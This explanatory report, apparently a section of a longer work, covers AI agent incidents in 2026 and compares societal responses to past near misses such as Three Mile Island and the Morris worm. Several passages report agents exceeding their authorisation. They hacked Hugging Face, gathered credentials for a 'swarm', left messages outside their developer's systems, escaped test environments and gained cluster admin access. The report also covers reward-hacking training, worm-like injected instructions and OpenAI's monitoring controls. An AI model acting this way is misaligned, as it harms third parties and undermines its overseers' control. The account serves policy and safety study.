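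| Russian espionage | People, who directed the campaign | Not reported | It rebuilt its malware, not its model | Anthropic investigated the use of its models | Published in September |

A worm that wrecks computers is easy to notice, but the agents of 2026 were mostly used to get information, so their victims could keep working without noticing anything. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but it is an AI company with unusually good monitoring. The two organisations that Anthropic alerted are probably more typical.

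### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Newspapers and AI companies said the agents had gone rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. Ahmed (2026) worries that such metaphors may add to the problem they are meant to explain, since the models acted beyond limits that somebody should have set for them. Calling an employee "rogue" shifts blame away from the employer, and "rogue AI" could do the same for a company that left a test unsupervised.

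The incidents can reasonably be blamed on the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had told models to hack, after turning off safeguards that would normally stop them. OpenAI had given many of its agents impossible tasks, and Anthropic had given its models false information about where they were. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its existing monitoring, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team over a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. ABC News reported that some people argued the outcome was not very surprising because OpenAI had chosen to turn off some safeguards.

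John Thickstun's suspicion that frightening stories help OpenAI raise money fits these events less well. Hugging Face reported the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for months. A company that simply wanted to advertise how dangerous its models were would have had little reason to keep quiet.

Missing safeguards explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but they do not fully explain why the agents tried. OpenAI had not directed its models to attack Hugging Face, and several agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined in. The unauthorised messaging began during training in May, before the July hacking test, and the agent that got online in September was also in training.

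In July, Anthropic thought its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. To investigate the cause, researchers trained a Claude model on 80 real training exercises that models could pass, or had passed, by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment suggests that flawed training can produce this behaviour, but not that it was the only cause of the real incidents.

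The argument is partly about what "rogue" means. Most of these agents were rogue in the sense that they acted outside what anyone authorised, but there is much less evidence that they were pursuing a lasting aim of their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* concluded that both companies' models seemed focused on finishing their tests. Some agents on OpenAI's message board fit that description least well, because they set aside their own tasks to collect passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". Even they were mostly trying to help one another pass the test.

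An accident can be a useful warning even if it was predictable. Whether the fault lay in the models, their training or the test, the models were skilled enough to break into well-run companies. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match that skill soon, and people who download those models can permanently remove the safeguards.

### How close these events came to a self-improving network

WannaCry comes closest to the feared self-improving network in how it spread. It copied itself to hundreds of thousands of machines whose owners could not easily remove it, but it never became more capable. None of the AI incidents is known to have involved a system that both copied itself and improved.

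The attack on Hugging Face was organised like such a network. Hundreds of agents divided up the work and passed on discoveries, so agents that joined later could do things the first ones could not. The group became more capable over several days while the underlying model stayed the same. Earlier, during training, OpenAI's reward system had reinforced some successful cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat again. That is a worrying way for a model to change, but the change came from the company's training process, and the model did not design a successor.

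The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. Their commands reached machines elsewhere, but OpenAI could cut off the attack by stopping its own test runs. If the model had copied itself to Hugging Face's servers and kept running there, stopping those runs would not have been enough.

Each of the other cases shared one feature with the feared network. On the German wiki, agents left messages outside their developer's systems that later agents could find. The agent in September sought help from another AI. Mythos 5's software package ran on strangers' machines that Claude had not chosen, although Anthropic does not describe the package spreading from those machines to others. The Russian group's agents came closest to a system that improves itself, but they were improving a hacking tool under human direction. A better hacking tool does not make the model that wrote it more capable.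 Too little is known about the Medicare case to compare anything beyond the breach itself.

The most worrying moment may have come on 19 July, the day OpenAI's alarm went off, when agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An AI system hiding in its developer's data centre would not have to search the internet for suitable chips, as a worm does, and it might be able to reach the systems that train its successors. OpenAI does not report that the agents tried to do this.

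## Do near misses make societies change course?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done far more damage than they did. Political scientists and psychologists have found that a disaster can change the law quickly if somebody has already prepared for the change, and that a narrow escape sometimes makes people bolder.

### How a shock leads to a new law

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon carried out about 250 interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to learn why governments take up some issues and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop mostly separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before any politician wants it. A big change becomes possible when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood coincide.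 Kingdon called this a policy window. Attention soon moves on, so the proposal that passes is usually one that somebody had already written.

Thomas Birkland applied this idea to disasters. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The takeover of the German wiki would not meet the last condition, because OpenAI knew about it months before anyone else.

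In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did, largely because seismologists and engineers had organised and came to hearings with proposals for research and building standards. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and Congress mostly discussed relief for their victims.

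A proposal can wait years for a policy window. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Television showed dying seabirds and otters, and 17 months later a new law made shipowners liable for more of the damage and began phasing in double hulls. But people usually identify a policy window after the law has passed, so Kingdon's theory is better at explaining past laws than predicting new ones.

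### Why a narrow escape can make people bolder

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations struggle to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the one whose mission failed.

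In another experiment, participants operated a simulated rover on Mars. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe dust storm, and driving through such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so the overall risk was 38%. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about the rover's lucky escapes in earlier storms. Three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others, according to a later *Harvard Business Review* article by the two researchers and Peter Madsen.

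Past luck can be a good reason to feel safer if nobody knows the true risk. Suppose someone thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. If the rover survives three storms, the lower figure becomes about 77% likely, and the estimated risk from the next storm falls from 25% to 17%. But Dillon and Tinsley's participants already had the failure rate. They felt less threatened by failure without necessarily thinking it had become less likely. Nobody knows the true risk from AI, so a harmless incident provides some evidence about it, but that evidence is much weaker for the next model if that model is more capable.

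Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the research to natural disasters in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Newswise reports that after a near miss, both risk specialists and members of the public chose less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who read about a harmless near miss with a hurricane were less likely to take precautions than people who read about one that did obvious damage. Dillon adds in *Close encounters* that the same event can seem to prove either that people are safe or that they are vulnerable. People could see the attack on Hugging Face as evidence for either conclusion.

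Most of these experiments asked individuals to make choices in imaginary situations, and evidence from real disasters is mixed. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents who had suffered little damage tended to expect little damage from the aftershocks, according to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*. But when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996, people who had evacuated did not generally ignore the next storm, Hurricane Fran. Near misses can even encourage caution. In Rosoff, Cui and John's *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, people who had a near miss with a cyberattack chose safer responses when the researchers described the options in terms of gains.

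Organisations can also learn to recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Madsen studied NASA's records and found that the agency catalogued near misses better, and made more use of them, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Tinsley thinks many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses, and that organisations often fail to make the changes that would have prevented the disaster.

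### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. One message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

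In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Specialists had suggested a direct link before the crisis, and negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The crisis gave both leaders a strong motive to finish this work, though public fear of radioactive fallout was also a reason for the treaty.

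Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, but the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to check compliance. The Soviet Union offered at most three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. The treaty therefore allowed underground testing, and Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The two countries went on building weapons, and their combined stockpile grew from about 29,000 warheads in 1962 to more than 60,000 in 1986.

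Specialists still disagree about which nuclear incidents came close to disaster (Chatham House, 2022). Secrecy makes the disagreement harder to settle, and Chatham House argues that secrecy also stops organisations learning from their mistakes. The incident with the submarine's torpedo became widely known only decades later, too late to influence the 1963 talks. By contrast, the US Air Force changed how it labelled and handled warheads after it reportedly mishandled six of them in 2007.

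### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island, the most famous American nuclear accident, followed a near miss. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. The company sent no new instructions to other plants.

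On 28 March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor running at nearly full power. Its operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on health, but about 140,000 people fled the area.

A presidential commission reported about seven months after the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new plants for about a year, then required better training and emergency plans. In December 1979 the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants and share lessons among them, which the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had failed to do.

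After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator issued no permits to build new reactors until 2012. Some opponents of AGI cite this as evidence that ordinary regulation can halt a technology for decades without a police state. But orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973. The accident added costs and delays to an industry that was already losing customers, whereas AI companies today are not losing customers.

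The accident did not end nuclear power either. Utilities finished many of the reactors they were already building, and the nuclear share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to about 20% in the 1990s. In 1973 the government had forecast that it would exceed half by 2000. Utilities made up much of the shortfall by burning coal, and air pollution from that coal has killed far more Americans than Three Mile Island did.

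### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet. He designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. Computers became extremely slow as the copies accumulated. By a rough estimate, the program reached 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then online.

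Programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon worked out how to stop the worm. They had trouble telling others, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could no longer receive email. DARPA, the defence research agency that had funded the internet's forerunner, responded within weeks by paying Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team (CERT). System administrators could telephone it at any hour, and it passed on warnings and fixes. Other countries copied the model. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

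CERT made it easier to respond to the next worm, but it could not require anyone to write safer software, and Congress did not make software companies liable for flaws in their products. Morris's worm spread partly by sending a program more data than it had set aside memory to hold. In 2003 the Slammer worm used the same type of flaw to infect about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, as it later did two months before WannaCry.

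### Laboratory leaks and COVID-19

In 1978 smallpox apparently escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked upstairs. Nobody had caught the disease naturally for almost a year. By 1984 every other laboratory known to hold the virus had destroyed its stocks or sent them to one of two approved sites, in the United States and the Soviet Union.

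Later leaks changed less. Within a year after doctors contained the 2003 SARS outbreak, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing leak infected nine people and killed one. In 2014 a US government laboratory may have exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax, and workers elsewhere found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the pause three years later and introduced a case-by-case review that examined only a handful of projects.

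COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths. Scientists still disagree about whether it passed naturally from animals to people or came from a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, argue that even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest virus experiments. Few researchers do this work, and in their view it has produced almost nothing of value. Many virologists disagree and say such experiments help them recognise dangerous viruses in nature.

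The United States moved to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, but other countries did not adopt a common rule. *If Anyone Builds It* says the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world that August, and suggests that the subject may now be harder to address because it has become a partisan issue. Governments also did surprisingly little of the work that would help in a pandemic of any origin, such as cleaning the air in public buildings or monitoring sewage for new viruses. They had responded much faster to the immediate emergency, when public money helped companies produce vaccines in under a year.

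### Why some events changed more than others

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might make a response more likely.

| Event | Clear cause | Visible victims | Remedy at hand | Opposition | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | Yes | Very few | Yes, after years of talks | Weak to a hotline, strong to a full test ban | Underground tests and the arms race |
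| Three Mile Island | Yes | None proven, but many people fled | Yes, better training and shared warnings | Weak, since few utilities wanted new reactors | Existing plants |
| Morris worm | Yes, within days | Few, mainly computer users | Yes, a central response team | Almost none | The sale of insecure software |
| COVID-19, as a warning about laboratories | No | Millions | Partly | Strong and increasingly partisan | Risky research in many countries |

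Of the four conditions, victims explain the least about whether societies change course. COVID-19 killed millions but barely changed the rules for laboratories, whereas the Cuban crisis led to two agreements within a year despite killing very few people. Fear can evidently substitute in part for actual harm. A clear cause seems to matter more, because people who accept that a laboratory might have started a pandemic can still refuse to change anything until someone proves it. The smallpox leak in Birmingham met all four conditions: officials knew which laboratory held the virus, the public knew the victim's name, destroying the stocks was simple, and few scientists still needed them.

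These events are well known, and a different selection might support a different conclusion. They match Birkland's finding that organised experts with a ready proposal achieve more after a disaster. An accident isn't strictly necessary, since the biologists at Asilomar acted without one.

In most of these cases people improved their defences and let the dangerous activity continue. The hotline made an accidental war less likely but removed no missiles. CERT helped administrators clean up after worms. Measures like these pass easily because hardly anyone loses money or power from them, whereas people who would lose from a ban will fight it.

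Better defences may also be the right response. American airlines have fewer than one fatal accident per 20 million flying hours, which they achieved by investigating crashes in detail while continuing to fly. Some opponents of an AI pause expect the same method to work for AI, because researchers can't discover every problem before people use a system. The method depends on surviving each failure and being able to find its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either will hold for AI. They expect that humanity wouldn't survive the first failure of a superintelligence, and AI developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved.

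### What people expect after an AI disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares think a frightening AI accident could prompt a minimal response or one that backfires. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could reply that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, and use the attack as a reason to build one. The United States reacted similarly when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Americans took the launch as a warning that they were falling behind, and within two years Congress had passed a large education law and roughly tripled the National Science Foundation's budget.

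They also describe how a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to them. Some American officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. An AI accident might similarly help politicians who already wanted a halt, even if the system involved was far from superintelligent. This is close to Kingdon's theory, though Iraq also shows that a prepared policy can be a bad one.

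Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, criticises fellow campaigners who hope that a disaster will persuade people to support their cause. She imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

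Elmore thinks people recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. She had studied the arguments about language and computing before ChatGPT appeared, and seeing a machine hold a conversation persuaded her to leave her job and start campaigning. Someone without that background might just have enjoyed the chatbot. She wants campaigners to teach people the general reasons advanced AI could be dangerous, because people who expect one particular accident may not recognise a different one.

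The history partly supports Elmore. After earthquakes, experts' earlier groundwork helped change policy. But in 1988, when most Americans had never heard of the internet, CERT opened within weeks because one agency could pay for it without asking the public or anyone who might object. A worldwide halt to AGI would need far broader support, so Elmore's point applies much more strongly to it than to a new emergency team like CERT.

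The writer Gwern Branwen makes a more basic objection, that people must interpret an event as a warning shot, and sceptics can decline to. A failed attempt by an AI system to do harm will often look clumsy or even funny. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. People shared the threats as jokes because it could not carry them out, and Microsoft adjusted the software. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that such an episode could leave people feeling safer than if it had never happened.

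Researchers who favour a halt have graded several possible incidents by how well they would work as warnings. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Incident | Why it might change minds | Why it might not lead to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone started with AI's help | It would be deadly and sudden | AI's role would be hard to prove, and people would want AI to help develop treatments |
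| A cyberattack on power, water or fuel | It would disrupt daily life, and people would probably connect it with AI | People already expect such attacks, and companies would buy AI for defence |
| Armed robots controlling crowds in a wealthy democracy | The pictures would be shocking | People might blame the police or the manufacturer |
| AI helping to direct a war | Commanders would see its power for themselves | Much would stay secret, and armies would want more of it |
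| New software that lets one drone defeat ten | Military experts would notice a sudden jump | Governments would invest more to keep up |

The researchers think it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. They count a response as adequate only if it prevents superintelligence from killing everyone, which is a demanding standard. Their grades are based on judgement rather than measurement. They left the case of an AI system escaping human control for later work, although it would be harder than the other cases to present as a reason for building more capable AI.

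Some opponents of a pause worry about overreaction instead. They point out that people seem to mind a death caused by a self-driving car much more than one caused by a human driver, and that this could delay a technology that saves lives. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. The cause was clear, the victim was visible, and the state could act quickly because it already required a permit. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

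## What did the incidents of 2026 change?

In the 20 weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI twice paused part of its training, leaders of rival companies called for slower progress, and President Trump persuaded six companies to sign a safety pledge. But by early December OpenAI was training again, developers had released stronger models, and no country had passed a binding limit on how capable AI may become. Some of the year's restraint began before the attack, so not all of it was a response.

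### Public opinion before the attack

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could do it safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, along with more than 100,000 other people. In 2023 the institute had asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no major developer stopped. The proposed ban would have no end date, but it would allow AGI that fell short of superintelligence.

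The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute itself campaigns for a ban. In a Gallup poll of more than 3,000 adults the same year, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

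Pollsters in the first half of 2026 mostly asked about the pace of AI. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the share at 71% in early May. In a poll of registered voters described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it.

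### Public opinion after the attack

If the attack had changed many minds, later polls should show more concern. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, two months after OpenAI's announcement. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% (with a margin of error of 2.9 points) thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, almost exactly Pew's figure from February.

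| Americans' view of the pace of AI | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too quick | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Almost nobody |

The two polls are hard to compare because so many of Pew's respondents were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too quick" was 75% in February and 65% in September. Concern may have fallen, or people who were unsure may have picked "about right" in the AP-NORC poll. Neither explanation suggests a large rise in concern.

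Democrats and Republicans may have become more divided over the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC put the figures at 76% and 54%. The pollsters used different methods, but the drop among Republicans is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Trump had attacked calls for a slowdown that month, which may have influenced his supporters. The debate about laboratory leaks became partisan in a similar way after COVID-19.

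Polls about pace can miss changes in how worried people are, because someone who was mildly worried in February and very worried in September would give the same answer both times. AP-NORC's published results also include no question about a ban, so they can't show whether support for one grew.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very important goal for the government. About as many said this of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A government could address much of this concern by helping people who lose their jobs, without restricting any model. Voters also had no obvious party to turn to, since 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI but 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

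### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a rival.

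Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the open letter's signers wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement was just as cautious. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's belief that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

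Even so, the request addressed a real obstacle, since better ways to check on rivals could make a worried developer more willing to hold back. It was also unusual for so many people to ask for the means to restrain their own industry.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It slowed Astra's development until it had better safeguards, as its existing safety policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

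On 18 August OpenAI announced broader restrictions. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to study the models' behavior. It also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, then allowed some to resume under tighter controls.

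OpenAI also set new monitoring rules. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff had to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. Altman said the monitoring required a lot of compute, and estimates put it at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. Because this expense is ongoing, it may be a more lasting restraint than a two-week pause.

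By early September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that the rollout had begun days earlier, about a month after OpenAI first raised the alarm.

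### The September calls for a slowdown

The argument inside OpenAI continued after the release. Some employees had resigned, and former researchers' warnings were spreading online. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that Altman discussed a voluntary pause at a staff meeting, one that rival companies would join. On 12 September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that both chief executives had publicly urged caution and that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares to the public.

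In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a determined group of agents might do. He thought similar but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

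Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so he compared studying their safety to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly, because they can study how current models misbehave.

He proposed three steps:

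- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded favourably.

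### The second pause

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got onto the internet. Five days later the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any work in which those models used tools. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers kept running. OpenAI abandoned the model's training run and planned to start a new one with more safety training. It also said it might need to pause again.

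OpenAI disclosed another risk the same day. In simulations, its researchers had found malicious instructions that spread like a worm, because an AI agent that read them would repeat them in its output to other agents. The company had seen no effect outside the simulations. It had kept quiet about the German wiki for months, so disclosing this risk before it had harmed anyone was a marked change.

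On 28 September OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is a good example of restraint, because customers pay for persistence.

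Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused training that it considered non-essential.

### What the companies kept doing

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, said that this training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff had needed about two and a half hours to stop one agent in September, so this is a large improvement in safety, but it does not limit what the models can learn to do.

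The two pauses together took up about 25 of the 137 days between OpenAI's announcement in July and 5 December. Neither covered all of OpenAI's work, and no other company stopped all frontier training at the same time. By comparison, the biologists' moratorium of 1974 lasted about seven months and applied to researchers everywhere. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 before the end of November.

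Competition continued even at the height of the alarm. On 29 September, while frontier training was still on hold, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). During Altman's speech, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

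In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build it first, and he believed that careful developers could make it safe. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and to let officials block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on capability the same day.

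Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would slow development but not stop it. If a company used each new model to build the next, 60-day waits would add 240 days to a year's work at four models a year, but only 60 days at one model a year. The wait would therefore restrain fast progress most, as Amodei wants, but a company could weaken its effect by making fewer, larger improvements.

### The US government

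The federal government took its strongest action before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack. On 12 June, in the same month as Trump's order on vetting models, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to a licensing system, even though Trump's order disclaims one.

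A demonstration of ability seems to have prompted the government to act. In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Officials can use existing security laws to restrict a model that foreign spies might want, but they have no comparable existing power over a company whose own test goes wrong.

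Over the autumn, Trump became more willing to talk about the danger of AI, but he still opposed strict rules. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

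Trump's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks. Developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test their controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure that managers fix any problems. They also agreed to ensure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways.

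The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". The accord might still be useful, because a company that ignored its own auditor would be easier to embarrass, and legislators could later turn the checks into law. But none of the four layers would stop a developer from making a model more capable.

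Congress had passed no AI legislation by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations of frontier models | No binding federal safety standards |
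| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The approval comes at release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended harm | Still only a draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a restraint that would slow progress toward AGI, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will control both houses from January and that their leaders have called for legislation. Democrats would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

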